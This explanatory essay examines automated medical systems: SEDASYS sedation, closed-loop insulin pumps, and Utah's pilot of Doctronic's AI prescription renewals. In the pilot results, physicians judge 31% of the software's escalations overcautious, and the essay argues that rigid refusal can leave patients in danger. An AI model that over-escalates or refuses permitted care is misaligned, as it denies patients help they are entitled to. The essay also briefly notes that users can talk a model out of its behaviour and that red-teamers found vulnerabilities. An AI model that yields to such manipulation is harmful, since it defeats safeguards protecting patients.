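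Twelve of the 496 SEDASYS patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five of the 504 (1.0%) who had the usual sedation. Five of the 12 reached general anaesthesia, compared with one patient in the other group. Differences between such small numbers could be due to chance. But these patients had left the domain during the procedure, and the staff caring for them had no training in general anaesthesia.

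### From refusal to approval

An advisory panel voted 8–2 in May 2009 to recommend approval with conditions, but the FDA told Ethicon in February 2010 that it could not approve the device, and formally denied approval that October. According to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), the agency considered the cases of deep sedation a "serious safety signal". Ethicon replied that none of the five patients who reached general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or run low on oxygen.

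The FDA also wanted Ethicon to compare SEDASYS with propofol given by somebody trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon argued that the right comparison was midazolam and an opioid, because SEDASYS would replace them. The right comparison depends on how hospitals would use the machine. If a hospital used SEDASYS to avoid paying for an anaesthetist, its patients would lose a safeguard that no patient in the trial had.

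Ethicon dropped its appeal in December 2011, when the FDA agreed to review the denial, as FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) reports. The FDA approved the device on 3 May 2013 with these limits:

- The patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild illness.
- They had to be having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy.
- The sedation could be no more than moderate.
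- The person managing it had to have training in propofol's effects and no other task during the procedure.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

The proposal that the FDA had refused already included the first three limits. The changes concerned the people around the machine. An independent group developed a new training programme with simulated emergencies, and the anaesthesia professional provided a further safeguard. In the earlier model of risk, these conditions mostly lower *c*, the rate of harm in fallback, rather than *e*, the share of operation outside the domain. Stopping the propofol is a good fallback for a patient who is still breathing, because the drug wears off in minutes, but a patient whose airway has closed needs somebody to open it.

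The FDA was willing to remove the last restriction if two further studies went well. In the first, with 866 patients, the restriction could have stayed in place if staff were confirmed to have missed a single alarm response. The second was to enrol 7,430 patients and allowed at most one rescue by an anaesthesia professional, and only if poor training had not caused it. The FDA lists both studies as terminated.

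### Why SEDASYS failed

The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed the machine from the start. Its objections included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review. Anaesthetists stood to lose income if SEDASYS succeeded, but the trial gave some support to the objection about loss of consciousness. After the approval, *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara, 2014) argued that these procedures often require deep sedation, which SEDASYS was not allowed to give.

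Ethicon withdrew the machine in March 2016 but denied that safety was the reason (Gapinski, 2016). The machine had undergone a serious recall the year before, when Ethicon found that disinfecting methods outside its instructions had degraded the control unit's plastic (ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*). Safe use also depended on following the cleaning instructions, and the patient monitors could not have detected whether staff had done so.

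The restrictions probably contributed to the failure. The limit on patients' health excluded many people who have colonoscopies. Clinics without an anaesthetist, where SEDASYS might have been most useful, could not use it without finding one. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, add that moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor doctors, that the machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, and that its dosing schedule was too slow. In Ethicon's early studies, the average procedure took less than seven minutes, so the three-minute starting dose was a long wait. The trial's high satisfaction scores suggest that moderate sedation suited many patients, but everybody in the trial had agreed to it.

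Payment seems to have mattered at least as much. Gapinski reports that SEDASYS cost about $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. But the professional charged the insurer separately, while the cost of SEDASYS came out of the hospital's fixed fee. Even with no restrictions on the device, if a hospital switched 1,000 patients a year from an anaesthetist to SEDASYS, insurers would save at least $600,000 and the hospital would pay $150,000 to $200,000.

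Two hospitals' experiences support that reading. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used SEDASYS for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then only for those who were hard to sedate by the usual method, because of supply costs and setup time. The restrictions had not changed, so they cannot explain the cutback. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures and reported better efficiency and patient satisfaction. The machine was useful there even with the restrictions, though they may have kept it from being profitable.

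### How a hybrid closed loop adjusts insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. An insulin pump delivers a slow background supply (basal insulin) and larger doses for meals (boluses).

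In a closed-loop system, software adjusts an insulin pump according to readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Current systems are called "hybrid" because the user still has to program insulin for meals, as *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains. The first on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. The FDA approved it in September 2016 for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes, according to *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*. The agency later extended the approval to children aged seven and over.

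In automatic mode, the 670G adjusted basal insulin every five minutes. Its algorithm was of a standard engineering type called proportional-integral-derivative control. In simplified form, the adjustment is:

adjustment = K₁ × gap + K₂ × accumulated gap + K₃ × rate of change

The gap is the glucose reading minus a target, and the three Ks are weights that the designers choose. In an invented example, suppose the target is 120 milligrams per decilitre and two people both read 160, but one is rising by 2 a minute and the other is falling by 2. Let K₁ be 0.01 and K₃ be 0.2, and ignore the accumulated gap. The first person's adjustment is 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8 extra units of insulin an hour. The second person's is 0.4 − 0.4, which is zero, because their glucose is already falling. A real controller also needs limits on how much insulin it can give.

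*Current Diabetes Technology* reports that the system could also stop insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose reached a preset low. To stay in automatic mode, users had to check the sensor against a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them. Without a valid calibration, the algorithm could not rely on the sensor, and the user had to return to preset basal rates, even in the middle of the night with normal glucose.

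### Results, and an adult in the house

The trial that led to the 670G's approval followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents for three months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that adults' time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre rose from 69% to 74%, and adolescents' from 60% to 67%. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* puts the gain at 1.2 hours a day for adults and 1.7 for adolescents. Time with low glucose (hypoglycaemia) also fell, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. But the trial had no control group, so training and closer attention may account for part of the improvement.

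*Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* describes a later trial of 111 children aged 7 to 13. Families had to measure glucose four to six times a day and have an adult with the child every night. These precautions were sensible, but they meant the trial tested the pump together with an adult who could take over. A teenager in a student flat who sleeps through alarms uses the same algorithm with less backup.

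A pump's benefit also depends on how long people leave it in automatic mode. Suppose an adult's glucose is in range 74% of the time in automatic mode and 69% in manual mode. If they use automatic mode for half of each week, their glucose will be in range 71.5% of the time, and they will get only half the benefit. Researchers therefore track both time in range and time in automatic mode. Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues (2022) did this for 71 children over six months in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*.

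Medtronic discontinued the 670G in 2021. Its successor, the 780G, has an adjustable target and can give correction boluses automatically, so the user has less to do when glucose is high. The FLAIR trial compared the two systems in adolescents and young adults. The 780G kept their glucose in range for more of the time and gave fewer alerts. Time in hypoglycaemia was similar, so giving this algorithm more authority did not produce more low glucose. The trial could not show which of the changes caused the improvement.

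Other systems divide manual from automatic operation in the same way. The FDA cleared a version of the algorithm for Insulet's Omnipod 5 in December 2025. This algorithm runs on the pump and uses recent sensor readings when automated mode is on (FDA 2025).

### Special controls for dosing software

SEDASYS had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. For insulin dosing software, the FDA created a separate category. Its order of 13 December 2019 placed the "interoperable automated glycemic controller" in class II, which is for devices of moderate risk. Devices in this category must meet special controls, which are requirements written for that type of device. A company with a similar product can seek clearance by showing that the product meets these controls and is equivalent to one already on the market.

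The category covers only the software that calculates doses and commands a pump. The FDA regulates compatible sensors separately, under its *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). A patient might therefore combine one company's sensor with another's algorithm, if the companies have designed them to work together. In February 2026 the FDA cleared a Medtronic algorithm that predicts low glucose and has no user interface of its own, so the pump or a phone app has to display its alerts, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026).

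Combining separate products makes the connections between them part of the operating domain. The special controls include requirements for interoperability, cybersecurity and clinical relevance, MobiHealthNews reports. The controller must be able to send a command securely and confirm that the pump has carried it out. For example, the connection might fail after the controller orders one unit of insulin but before the pump replies. The patient may then get too little insulin if the controller counts the unit as delivered, or twice the dose if it repeats the order. The FDA acknowledged that lost communication, wrong calculations and delayed delivery could still cause harm even after it had assessed a system.

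Sensor errors are harder to catch because the software uses the same readings to choose the dose and to decide whether the patient is safe. If the true glucose level is 80 mg/dL and the sensor reads 140, the controller may add insulin and the low-glucose alarm will not sound. Waymo's cars had a similar weakness at freeway closures. A finger-prick test provides a check that does not depend on the sensor, but each test adds to what the patient has to do.

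### Tight limits and broken sleep

A designer who wants to catch more sensor errors can make the system hand back control at smaller signs of trouble. Suppose the sensor has a dangerous error on ten of 1,000 nights. A strict check catches nine of the errors but raises 90 false alarms, while a looser check catches five and raises ten.

| | Strict check | Looser check |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with an alarm | 99 | 15 |
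| Dangerous errors that trigger an alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Share of alarms the patient deals with properly | 50% | 95% |
| Dangerous errors corrected, on average | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The strict check detects almost twice as many errors but leads to slightly fewer corrections, because a patient woken every tenth night learns to silence the alarm and go back to sleep. It also gives the patient 84 more bad nights, and some people would switch off automatic mode. These figures are invented, and the strict check would do better than the looser one if patients kept responding to it. A company therefore has to test the alarms with people who live with the pump, because a laboratory test of the sensor cannot measure how patients respond.

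The FDA file for one controller, which Innolitics reproduces, states that people who cannot notice alerts or alarms should not use it. This restriction cannot sensibly exclude everyone who sleeps, although a heavy sleeper may be nearly as unable to notice an alarm for eight hours a night. A partner or parent can help, as in the children's trial, but the pump cannot detect whether one is at home.

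The danger of handing back control also depends on what happens if nobody responds. A pump in manual mode can continue to deliver basal insulin at preset rates, which is how many patients managed before automation. This is usually much less dangerous than a car stopped in front of an ambulance, but the preset rate may be too high for somebody whose glucose is already falling. Stopping insulin is safer in that case, but only for a while, since a long interruption can lead to ketoacidosis. Handing back control was safer with SEDASYS, because stopping propofol normally just woke the patient, and an alarm called staff who were already in the room.

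### Who chose the target

Each device controls the supply of one drug to one person, who receives the benefit and most of the risk, so the software never has to weigh one patient's life against another's. To choose a dose, it needs a target or ceiling, measurements of how far the patient is from it, and limits on how fast the dose may change, but not a moral theory. Wallach and Allen call this operational morality, because people have worked out the acceptable responses beforehand.

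Those people still made value judgements. Ethicon and the FDA limited how deeply SEDASYS could sedate a patient, and the doctor chose a dose rate within that limit. Deeper sedation might have made some patients more comfortable, but with a greater risk to their breathing. The limit settled that trade-off for every patient, including any who would have accepted the risk to avoid remembering the procedure.

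The choice of a glucose target is similar. A lower target reduces the damage that high glucose does over decades but leaves a smaller margin before glucose falls dangerously low. The 780G's adjustable target gave patients and their doctors more say in this choice. A man who lives alone and has had seizures in his sleep may want a higher target than a woman whose husband wakes at every alarm. The software can follow either target without comparing the reasons for them.

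The pump also cannot detect when the reasons for its glucose target have changed. If the man becomes terminally ill, avoiding kidney damage in 20 years no longer matters to him, and he may prefer a higher target and fewer alarms. The pump will keep working towards the old target until he or somebody caring for him changes it.

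## Language models in clinical use

An insulin pump cannot detect that its user has become terminally ill, but a program built on a large language model might, because the user could tell it. Such models are trained on huge amounts of text to reply to whatever people type. Accepting any text also makes them the hardest systems to confine. The eye-screening software receives only photographs, whereas a patient who asks a chatbot for more blood pressure tablets can also mention a rash, a pregnancy or thoughts of suicide.

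Utah is testing whether restriction can still work. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a New York company, renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals.

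### What Utah waived

Utah law normally requires a licensed person to authorise a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, commits the state's licensing division not to enforce that requirement against Doctronic's prescription renewals. It also commits the division not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised. The waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. It does not affect federal law or a patient's right to sue.

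The domain is narrow on paper. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The signed list has 192 entries, from vitamins to apixaban, which prevents blood clots. It leaves out controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
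2. The software compares the photograph with dispensing records from Surescripts, a prescription data network. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The software asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and whether the drug is working.
4. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the request to a physician licensed in Utah.

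Patients can request a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

Physicians oversee the software less closely as the pilot proceeds. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check only 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but it sets no minimum scores.

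These numbers are small for detecting rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Monthly sampling is weaker still. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance.

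### When a renewal stops being routine

Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that if a patient renewing a prescription mentions a headache or a rash, for example, a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. The drug is still on the list and the dose is the same, so the request remains inside the domain by every limit a simple program could check.

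The state has since tried to turn more of this judgement into rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and adding set questions and compulsory physician visits for some of the riskier drugs that would stay. The table compares the kinds of limit.

| Limit | What the software needs to enforce it |
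|---|---|
| The drug is on the list | A name to compare |
| The dose has not changed | A readable label and an up-to-date dispensing record |
| A physician has seen the patient by day 90 | A date |
| A patient on apixaban has no signs of bleeding | Accurate answers to set questions |
| The drug still suits the patient | An understanding of the whole conversation, and perhaps test results |

Ordinary code can enforce the first three without the language model. Set questions also help, because under the memorandum any patient who answers yes would go to a physician, and the software would not have to weigh the answer. But suppose a woman on apixaban answers no to every question about bleeding, then adds that she has lately been getting breathless on the stairs. She may be anaemic from bleeding that she has not noticed. No question covered breathlessness, so the software has to recognise the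 possible link to bleeding itself.

A language model may well make the judgement a clinical case requires, which is a good reason to use one. But as with Waymo's cars at freeway closures, a single misunderstanding can cause the model both to make the wrong decision and to miss that the case is no longer routine.

Some changes in a patient's health never come up in conversation. A dispensing record shows what a pharmacy supplied, but not the patient's kidney function, blood pressure or hospital notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that such information matters most in chronic care, which is the setting of the pilot. It nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline for their reasons. A requirement would have excluded many people without a regular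 doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of adults in Utah.

The office mainly argued that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record would help most, but its own examples count against this. It mentions that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and that a dispensing record lacks thyroid tests. The signed list included both metformin and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The office's comparison with ordinary practice is more persuasive, because busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records.

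### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious.

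| | Physician thought a renewal or less caution was appropriate | Physician wanted more information or agreed with escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Software escalated | 87 | 193 |

By the physicians' standard, 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a routine renewal, and the software escalated 193 of them. In the earlier model of risk, this makes *d*, the chance of catching an exit from the domain, about 75%. The software would have renewed the other 65 prescriptions if nobody had checked.

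The 65 patients would not necessarily have come to harm, since a physician may want a blood test that turns out normal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and in its own analysis, Doctronic rated no disagreement as worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk". But physicians were still approving every request, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

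Doctronic had also given the state a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, because a patient with a sore throat can describe most of what matters, while someone who has taken the same heart drug for six years may feel fine as their kidneys fail.

### The medical board and the question of liability

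The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April it asked for an immediate suspension, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient before every refill. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This addressed the board's concern about the first phase of the pilot but not the later phases.

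Doctronic's founders replied that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication as prescribed. Delayed renewals must account for some of these deaths, but people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which faster renewals would not fix. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit.

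It is also uncertain who would pay for a mistake. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Yet its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, when a renewal cost $4. In its May memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University still found the contract unclear about accountability and warned that, once a system had been accepted, vendors might change it with less scrutiny.

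Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October it announced three more pilots with tighter terms. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that these include clearer liability provisions and outside evaluation. One of the companies, August AI, will also renew prescriptions, starting with about 148 drugs graded by risk.

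Another company, Nolla Health, may issue first-time prescriptions, but only for acne and only from eight creams and gels. To move to a phase with less oversight, its software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no case that called for an immediate stop, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91% would fall short. Nolla's mistakes are likely to be less harmful, even though no doctor has prescribed the drug before, because a mistaken acne cream usually causes dry skin, while a mistaken renewal of apixaban can cause a fatal bleed.

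### The FDA's position

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it told Politico in January that the matter fell outside its purview, although a former FDA chief counsel thought authorisation might yet be required.

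In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, provided it advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for the advice. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its approach to software that offers a professional a single recommendation. The exemption still does not cover software that advises patients directly. The FDA also revised its guidance on wellness products that month, but that policy covers low-risk products for healthy living, which do not include software that renews a heart drug.

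In October 2023 the FDA stated that none of the devices it had authorised ran on a large language model. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee has since met twice to discuss generative AI, which produces new text or images. In November 2024 members stressed monitoring after launch and openness about how such devices work. In November 2025 they considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression, including how it should respond to a suicidal patient and when a human should step in. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but no generative device for mental health.

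### What patients leave out

A model that does well on medical questions may still do badly with patients. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Each person read medical scenarios written by doctors, then named a relevant condition and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

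The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some users gave the model incomplete information, and some did not act on a correct suggestion.

All three models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were acting out a scenario, and a person with real chest pain might describe it more fully. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well people would do, and this finding should stay relevant for longer. A developer therefore cannot assume that a better score on such tests means better help.

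Doctronic's software asks the questions itself, which should reduce omissions. But Utah's results cannot show by how much, because the physicians based their judgements on the information the software had gathered. If a patient on apixaban never mentioned that she also takes ibuprofen, which raises her risk of bleeding, the physician and the software could agree and both be wrong. A better test would have a clinician interview a sample of patients without seeing the software's notes.

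### An operational design domain for general AI

Utah negotiated its boundary. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed a systematic method, which extends the operational design domain (ODD) from vehicles to AI in general. Khlaaf argued that developers should assess each intended use separately, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk as a whole. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general.

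A vehicle's ODD lists roads and weather, while Khlaaf's version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can enter the system, legally protected characteristics, and the organisation's assets. Assessors identify hazards in each category and rate each hazard's severity and likelihood.

Khlaaf's method lists pregnancy and language among protected characteristics. Utah mentions multilingual support as a possible benefit of its pilot, so under this method Doctronic would need to show that its software recognises a description of bleeding in Spanish as reliably as in English. Khlaaf also asks what a human in the process is there to do. In the pilot's third phase, the named prescriber may never see the request, so it is hard to say how naming a prescriber improves safety.

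The method helps less with the woman who is breathless on the stairs. An assessor could list "patient mentions a new symptom" as a hazard, but the software would still have to recognise the symptom in the middle of a conversation. Khlaaf accepts that rating the likelihood of a miss is an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns and not what it learns. An operational design domain (ODD) for a language model can therefore define the permitted task clearly, but detecting when a conversation has moved outside it remains as uncertain as before.

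### Training a model on values

Some developers try to build the judgement in. In January 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training. The company sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create biological weapons, but generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. Its reason, similar to Wallach and Allen's, is that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. A model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that does not serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

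A company that builds a product on Claude can restrict it to one task. Under the constitution, the model should still tell users what it cannot help with and point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. This gives a prescription renewal service a fallback for messages outside its domain. If a user types that he has taken all his tablets at once, a model trained this way should respond to the danger, even though a drug list has no entry for that situation.

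The evidence that language models exercise good judgement in clinical use is encouraging but incomplete. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. The criteria include whether a reply seeks missing information and whether it refers emergencies to hospital. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60%, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o, and newer models have scored higher than both. But another language model marked the replies, most of the conversations were artificial, and a high score could reflect medical knowledge rather than good values. The average score also doesn't show how bad the worst replies are.

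Khlaaf also objects to equating aligned values with safety. A system that does exactly what well-meaning designers intended can still cause harm, so somebody has to look for hazards separately. For example, a model with good values might try to spare a patient a gap in treatment by renewing a drug that her last blood test showed she should stop taking. Better values would not prevent this error, because the model never received the test result.

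A check outside the model can come close to guaranteeing that no opioid renewal reaches a pharmacy, whatever the patient types or the model replies, but it cannot guarantee that renewing a permitted drug is wise. Training on values can make a model more likely to notice that a patient is breathless, but it does not guarantee this, and a persistent user may talk the model out of its usual behaviour. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, and the state relied partly on hard stops to block access to controlled drugs.

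A service can use both restriction and judgement, with code controlling what the software may do and a trained model deciding what to tell the patient. Suppose a man will run out of levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, tonight. The drug was not on Doctronic's list, so the software must refuse to renew it, but stopping it suddenly could bring on seizures. If the software only refused, it would stay within its domain but leave him in danger. The model could also tell him that a Utah pharmacist who has his prescription on file may be able to give him an emergency supply without waiting for his doctor.
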